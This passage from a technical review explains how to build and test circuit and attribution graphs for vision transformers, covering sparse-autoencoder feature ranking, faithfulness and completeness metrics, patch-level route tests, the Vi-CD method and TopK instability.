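The absolute values keep opposite signs from cancelling. Multiplying by the activation in step 3 gives inactive features a score of zero. When the researchers ranked features by sensitivity alone, 96% of the top 128 were inactive at all the selected patches, so the graph would have included edges from features that are not in the image.

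For the main test, Gu and colleagues sampled 128 class-token features and five images per feature from NABirds, a collection of bird photographs. They compared the method with moving the same patches along the raw gradient by the same total amount. After each edit, they fed the decoded image back into DINOv3 and measured selectivity, the change in the target feature divided by the average change in the other class-token features. At K = 32 and above, selectivity was higher than with the raw gradient. The effect levelled off near K = 128, and doubling K to 256 increased the response by only 6–11% in the settings they report. The target feature moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of edits, compared with 64.4% when they edited and measured single patch features.

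Part of the sparse edit's advantage comes from decoding and re-encoding the image. Inside the network, the raw gradient changes the class-token feature much more than the sparse edit does. For a perturbation equal to 1% of the length of all patch vectors combined, the average change was 180.9 for the raw gradient and 44.8 for the sparse edit with K = 128. At 3%, the raw gradient's internal change was still larger, but its effect became negative after decoding, while the sparse edit kept a third of its effect. The comparison therefore shows that the sparse direction produces more usable images, but not that 128 features account for most of what activates the class-token feature.

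In another experiment, more relevant to building a graph, editing the top-ranked patch features changed the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked. The edits to the top features were larger, but relative to edit size, their effect was still about ten times that of random features. The ranking thus picks out features that affect the target. Testing whether the selected features are enough would require removing all the others and measuring how much of the target's activation remains.

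In all three decompositions the paper shows, the highest-ranked feature is an "elsewhere" feature, which fires more strongly around the bird than on it. In one case it scores 79.1 and the next feature scores 24.9. Its average activation there is 340, so it would score high even with modest sensitivity. The score implies a baseline of zero, so a feature that is strongly active in almost every image can rank first without distinguishing one image from another. Subtracting each feature's average activation would correct for this.

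The method covers only the last block. A single attention step separates the two autoencoders, so every traced route runs directly from a patch feature to the class token. The patch features already contain whatever earlier layers moved between patches. To extend the graph, a builder can treat each selected patch feature as a new target and repeat steps 1 to 3 one layer earlier.

### Which layers the class token draws on

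In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that the class token of CLIP ViT-B/32 has few active features in early layers and many from about layers 6–7 onward. Patch tokens have 300 to 700 active features throughout. A graph of this model therefore needs few class-token nodes in its first half. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found an activation dimension with large values at patches and almost none at the class token, which lets layer normalization treat the two differently. This is another reason to use the class token's own layer-normalization divisors, and perhaps its own autoencoder.

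Chatzoudis and colleagues measured which layers supply the class token. In their cross-layer transcoders, the sparse features $z_i$ of each layer i add a separate term to the MLP output of layer j:

$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i\to j}$$

Layer i's share is the projection of its term onto the whole reconstruction. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the class token's MLP outputs draw on many layers, including some early ones, while patch tokens' MLP outputs draw mostly on their own layer.

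To check the transcoders, the researchers replaced all 12 MLPs of CLIP ViT-B/32 and classified images from 100 ImageNet classes. These are the results for the version that keeps the 128 largest positive features:

| Tokens at which transcoders replace the MLPs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.42% |
| Class token only | 80.86% |
| Patch tokens only | 68.74% |
| All tokens | 68.90% |

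Nearly all the loss in accuracy comes from replacing the MLPs at the patch tokens. Ordinary transcoders, which read only their own layer, did about as well, with 80.46% accuracy when they replaced the MLPs at the class token and 70.10% at all tokens. Accuracy fell less with smaller patches. In ViT-B/16, replacing the MLPs at all tokens lowered it from 84.34% to 80.94%.

The result for the class token may be less impressive than it looks, because what CLIP's MLPs add directly to the class token is nearly the same for every image. That is why replacing it with an average barely lowers accuracy. A transcoder that reproduced only this constant part might also score close to 80%. The constant part could affect the layer shares too. When Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring layer's term from the last MLP's reconstruction, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 74.9%. When they kept only the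 top four layers, it was 80.6%. Removing a term also removes its average, so the drop doesn't show how much of the term was specific to the image. Computing the shares after subtracting each term's average would answer both questions.

These shares measure how much a token draws on each layer, not which parts of the image it depends on. A patch token that draws mostly on its own layer may still depend on the whole image through attention. A large share for layer 3 at the class token refers to features that were at the class token in layer 3, and doesn't show which patches they came from. The paper leaves attention to future work, so a builder who wants to find the patches has to add the attention edges into the class token at layer 3 and draw a source map for each of its features there.

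## Testing whether the graph has the routes right

If a graph has an edge from the wheel feature in the patches showing a truck's rear wheel to the class token, removing that feature from those patches should lower the logit for "truck". Edge scores come from gradients and frozen attention, so the graph's builder has to test such predictions by changing activations and running the model. The usual measures test whether a circuit contains the right features, but testing the routes between patches takes other experiments.

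### Faithfulness, completeness and causality

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* scores its circuits with three measures. Let m(C) be the model's output when the features in circuit C keep their activations and a replacement value stands in for every other feature. G is the full graph, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every feature has its replacement value. Faithfulness is

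$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Completeness applies the same formula to the rest of the graph, f(G∖C). A low value is good because it means little of the output remains without the circuit.

Suppose the output is 8 in the intact model, 1 with every feature replaced and 6.6 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (6.6 − 1) / (8 − 1) = 0.8. If the output is 1.7 with the circuit replaced and everything else intact, completeness is (1.7 − 1) / (8 − 1) = 0.1. A circuit that omits features that lower the logit can have a faithfulness above 1. Kim and colleagues count such values as 1, so omitting those features doesn't lower the score.

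Causality measures effects inside the model. The researchers replace the circuit's features in layer ℓ and record the fall Δd in each circuit feature d of a later layer ℓ′:

$$\text{causality} = \frac{1}{|V_{\ell'}|}\sum_{d \in V_{\ell'}} \frac{\Delta d}{d}$$

Here $V_{\ell'}$ is the set of circuit features in layer $\ell'$. If the set contains three features whose activations of 4, 2 and 5 fall by 2, 1.5 and 1, causality is the average of the fractional drops 0.5, 0.75 and 0.2, or about 0.48.

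The measures can rank methods differently. A method adapted from convolutional networks scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on causality for the supervised ViT (57.2% against 54.5%) but much lower on faithfulness (56.3% against 94.1%). Completeness separates circuits poorly, since even randomly chosen features scored 78.1% on a reversed scale where 100% is best.

### Why a pooled circuit can pass all three

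The tests for faithfulness, completeness and causality use only a circuit's list of features, so they don't measure whether its edges are right. Suppose two circuits include the same wheel and truck features, but one has an edge from the rear wheel and the other from the front wheel. The faithfulness test keeps the wheel feature at all 197 tokens, and the model's own attention moves it as usual, so both circuits get the same score. They also get the same scores for completeness and causality, because those tests replace the wheel feature at every token at once. A list of the same features with no edges would score just as high.

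In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test of this kind can overstate a circuit's accuracy. They worked with language models, using attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and compared two ways of evaluating each circuit. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of a node in the circuit, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation.

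An edge-level test would show if a pooled graph connects the wrong features, but not if it connects the right features at the wrong patches, because a pooled edge covers all pairs of patches.

### Replacing a feature at some patches only

The simplest test of the routes is to replace a feature only at the patches named in the graph, then at an equal number of other patches. The feature must be about equally strong at the other patches. If it is inactive there, replacing it changes nothing, and almost any graph would pass.

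In this invented example, a wheel feature is active at six patches on a truck's rear wheel and six on its front wheel. According to the graph, the rear wheel contributes 1.8 to the truck logit and the front wheel 0.3. The builder replaces the feature and measures how far the logit falls. The last three columns show possible results.

| Where the builder replaces the wheel feature | Predicted fall | Graph is right | Wrong patches | Either wheel is enough |
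|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rear patches | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Six front patches | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| All 12 patches | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A pooled test measures only the bottom row, where all three results are the same and agree with the graph. If the front patches matter as much as the rear ones, that is evidence against the graph. In the last column, the graph is wrong in a different way. The model needs only one of the wheels, so their contributions don't add together as they do under frozen attention.

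An intervention needs a control even when it works. Mazur and colleagues tried to override their image generator's tendency to make stop signs and ladybugs red by suppressing a "red" feature together with three others. The images had the requested colour 82.1% of the time when the three came from the circuit graph, and 76.7% of the time when they were features that often fire together with the red one. That difference was not statistically significant, though the graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. Success at changing the colour was therefore weak evidence for the graph's edges, because choosing features without the edges worked almost as well.

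### Cutting one edge in one head

Replacing the wheel feature at patch p affects every token that reads from p. To test a single edge, the builder leaves the feature in place and removes it only from what head h copies to patch q. With attention and normalization frozen, the head's output at q changes by

$$\Delta o^h_q = -A^h_{q\leftarrow p}\,W^h_{\mathrm{OV}}\,d_i\,\big(a_i(p) - a_i'\big)$$

where $a_i'$ is the replacement activation. The builder adds this vector to the head's output at q and runs the rest of the model normally, with later attention free to respond.

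If only one attention block lies between the wheel feature and the truck feature, cutting the edge between them should lower the truck feature's preactivation by almost exactly the edge score. This agreement follows from the arithmetic, so it shows only that the code is right. Checking whether later features and the logit fall as predicted tests the graph itself. If they hardly change, or if cutting edges with low scores changes them just as much, that is evidence against the graph.

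Before rejecting an edge, the builder should cut it in all heads of the layer together, because another head may carry the same information. To check for missing edges, the builder has to keep the graph's edges, replace what all the others carry, and see whether the logit is preserved, because cutting only edges that are in the graph can't reveal missing ones.

There are too many edges to cut each one, but a gradient can suggest candidates. Haklay and colleagues do this in language models by replacing the whole value vector that one token reads from another. They estimate the effect as

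$$\Delta m \approx (\Delta o^h_q)^\top\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial o^h_q}$$

Replacing the key at p instead tests why q attends to p, but it also changes q's other attention weights.

### Moving an object, and swapping two

If a graph has the right routes, the edges from an object should start from its new position when the object moves. To test this, the builder cuts out the truck, fills the hole with plausible background and pastes the truck exactly 48 pixels, or three patches, to the right. Shifting it by a whole number of patches keeps the contents of most of the truck's patches identical. Edges from the wheel should now start three columns further right. If they still start from the old patches, which now show only background, they represent something about that location rather than about the wheel.

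Some nodes, including the class token, position detectors and storage patches, should stay in place when the object moves. A shift of only a few pixels is a different test because it changes how the patch grid divides the object, which affects features such as Kim and colleagues' corner detector.

Comparing the lists of edges before and after the move can be misleading. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits looked different, but they worked on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most word groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A better test is therefore to take the original graph, move its patch labels by three columns and run it on the new image. If it does as well as a newly built graph,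 the differences between the two lists don't matter.

Swapping two objects tests whether each property stays with its object. Suppose a photograph shows a truck on the left and a bicycle on the right, at similar sizes. After the swap, the edge into the truck feature should start from the truck's wheel, now on the right. If it starts from the bicycle's wheel because that wheel is now on the left, the edge is tied to the location, not the truck. Moving the truck alone might not reveal this mistake, since no other wheel would take its old place.

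A pooled graph should look nearly the same before and after the swap, whichever wheel supplied the evidence. Because it can't fail this test, passing is not evidence that the graph has the routes right.

A test is more useful if we know it can detect a difference when there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. Their method found different circuits in these models. For images, a builder could train a small vision transformer on a task whose answer depends on a marked patch, then check that the route tests identify that patch.

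### What to put in place of the activation

Every test above depends on the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, the obvious choice, is arbitrary for a model's components and has no reason to be neutral. Zero makes more sense for sparse features, because it means that the feature is absent. The median that Kim and colleagues use is also zero for any feature that fires in fewer than half of all cases, so the choice between zero and the median matters only for features that are usually active.

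The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on how it is tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-evaluated a well-known language-model circuit and got different scores depending on whether it replaced nodes or edges. Replacing activations with those from other inputs gave systematically lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. The score also rose with the number of examples used to compute the average.

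In images, the replacement also determines which evidence the test can detect:

| Replacement | When it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Features that are usually off | Removes a constant that later layers may rely on |
| Median or mean over a dataset | Features that are active in most images | May combine values that never occur together |
| Same patch in another image | When the activations have to be realistic | Adds evidence for whatever the other image shows |
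| Same patch after inpainting the object | Separating an object from its background | Hides evidence that comes from the background |

The inpainted image is the best choice for most route tests. It has the same layout as the original, so a truck patch receives the activation of the road or wall that might have been there. However, background patches keep nearly the same activations, so replacing them has little effect even if the model relies on them. To test whether a model recognises trucks by the road, the builder has to keep the truck and replace the background.

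### Vi-CD: testing edges one at a time

Żukowska and colleagues test every edge directly, in a much coarser graph. Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery) is their method for finding the connections that a vision transformer needs to recognise one class. The graph has nodes for whole heads and MLP blocks, and one extra node per attention block that collects the input for all its heads. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the extra nodes reduce the edges into attention from 10,440 to 870, but an edge into the block no longer shows which head used the information.

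The method works as follows:

1. Take 128 correctly classified images of the class, and an inpainted copy of each without the object.
2. Run the model on both and store what each node adds to the residual stream.
3. For one edge, replace the sender's contribution with its value from the inpainted copy, and measure the change in the logit of the class.
4. If the change is below a threshold, remove the edge from the circuit and keep the replacement. Otherwise restore the original value.
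5. Continue with the next edge until all have had a test.

At any point, the input to node v is

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big[\,i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\,\big]$$

where $r_u$ is the contribution of node u, x is the original image, $\tilde x$ is the inpainted copy, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others. Because removed edges stay removed, the method can detect redundancy. If two edges carry the same evidence, it can drop one, but removing the other will then lower the logit.

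On a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly all of the accuracy with about 200 of the 2,041 edges (under 10%). Two gradient-based methods did worse. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient, did little better than removing edges at random. EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps, needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD for similar accuracy. The pattern was similar on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Feature graphs also rank edges by gradients, so these results are a reason to test their strongest edges directly. However, the comparison didn't include the gradient corrections that Kim and colleagues use.

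Faithfulness here means accuracy on images of the target class. This measure is lenient because a circuit that output "zebra" for every image would score 100% on zebras. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes, and report that the merged circuits can distinguish the two classes.

The researchers also tested whether the circuits are useful for changing the model. In a typographic attack, someone puts a misleading word on an image, and CLIP classifies the image by the word. The researchers found circuits for 13 such words and suppressed the effect of the text along the circuits' edges. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

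Another experiment used weapon circuits to stop a model from matching harmless images with captions that had danger-related words added. The error rate fell from 11.68% to about 5%. Using the same number of random edges instead lowered it to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

Vi-CD can be used to check a feature graph, but it can't replace one because its nodes don't specify features or patches. If most of the evidence in the feature graph passes through head 3 of layer 10, Vi-CD should usually keep at least one edge from that head.

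### How stable the graphs are

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of images. The circuits had a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits) of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 200 edges share about 165. Of all edges, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Most edges from attention heads, which carry information between patches, were unstable. Using more images made the circuits more consistent.

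The researchers suggest that the model has several partly overlapping circuits that can do the same job. This fits the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. The absence of an edge from a single run is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Feature graphs built with TopK autoencoders can also be unstable because these autoencoders keep only the k highest-scoring features. Li (2026) studied this cutoff in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Suppose k = 2, three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, and an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8. The second feature's activation drops from 3.0 to zero, and the third feature, which was not in the graph, jumps from zero to 2.9. A standard graph predicts that the second feature's activation falls only to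 2.8.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK autoencoders on adjacent layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small language models. In 74% to 89% of cases, switching off one feature changed which features the next autoencoder selected. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in activations in those cases.

Li's solution is the margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features and then selects the top k again:

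$$\hat z_{\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat z_{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p})$$

Here p is the vector of scores before selection, z is the vector of activations after it, $\widehat{\Delta p}$ is the predicted change in the scores, and P keeps only the features that were active before. On one Pythia-70M pair, the median error in the predicted activation changes fell from 0.739 to 0.121. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. On a pair of ReLU autoencoders, which have no such cutoff, the standard graph's error was 0.075.

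Better predictions of the features did not give better predictions of the output. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The margin graph's predictions were off by 0.285 logits on average, the standard graph's by 0.146, and a prediction of no change by 0.237. When features enter or leave, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes more than the model's real activations do, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test held that error fixed, as circuit graphs usually do with their error nodes, so the excess remained.

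The graph also depends on the choice of autoencoder. Li rewrote the graph from one training run in terms of the features from another run with a different random seed. This recovered 85% of the graph when all of the second run's features were available, but only 47% when limited to the features active in the second run's own graph. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff.

Li tested no vision models. The experiments changed one token while holding the others fixed, so the results cover influence within a token but not edges that run through attention between patches. But the instability comes from the TopK rule, which several vision graphs also use. In the transcoder graphs of Ding and colleagues, the edge formula holds only while the downstream feature stays among the top 1,024. Li's autoencoders selected 16 or 32 features, so the jumps may be smaller in vision models with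 a larger k, though more features may cross the cutoff.

The cutoff can also distort the causality score. In the example with three features, the second feature's activation falls by 100% although its score before selection changes by less than 7%. Comparing the scores before selection avoids this problem. Mazur and colleagues trace the preactivation of their target feature instead of its activation. Anyone using a TopK dictionary can measure the risk by switching off one feature at one patch, running the next block and counting how many tokens change their selected features.

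### Symptoms and likely causes

Error nodes are worth checking even when a graph is easy to read. In the Granny Smith circuit, Kim and colleagues write that the error term appears to play a significant role between layers 8 and 9, where the feature for this kind of apple first appears. An error node can also be large because of the search algorithm. In Mazur and colleagues' graphs, error nodes include features that the algorithm found but did not trace further.

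| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Large error nodes | Poor reconstruction at these tokens, or a search that stopped too early | Measure the reconstruction error at each patch, then extend the search |
| Edges vanish after a shift of a few pixels but survive a shift by a whole patch | The feature depends on how the object falls on the patch grid | Report the edge for this alignment only |
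| Edges vanish even after a shift by a whole patch | The feature is close to the TopK cutoff, or the information is in a storage patch | Compare scores before selection, and check the norms and incoming attention of the patches |
| High faithfulness, but the named patches matter no more than others | The test replaced features at all patches together, or the feature fires away from its evidence | Replace the feature at selected patches, and compare its activation map with its evidence map |
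| Cutting a strong edge has no effect | Other heads carry the same information, or later layers compensate | Cut the edge in all heads, and watch the next few layers as well as the logit |
| A random circuit of the same size scores almost as well | The measure or the replacement is too lenient | Use an edge-level test and an inpainted image |
| Each sample of images gives a different circuit | Several routes can do the same job, or the sample is too small | Use more images, and keep the edges that appear in most runs |
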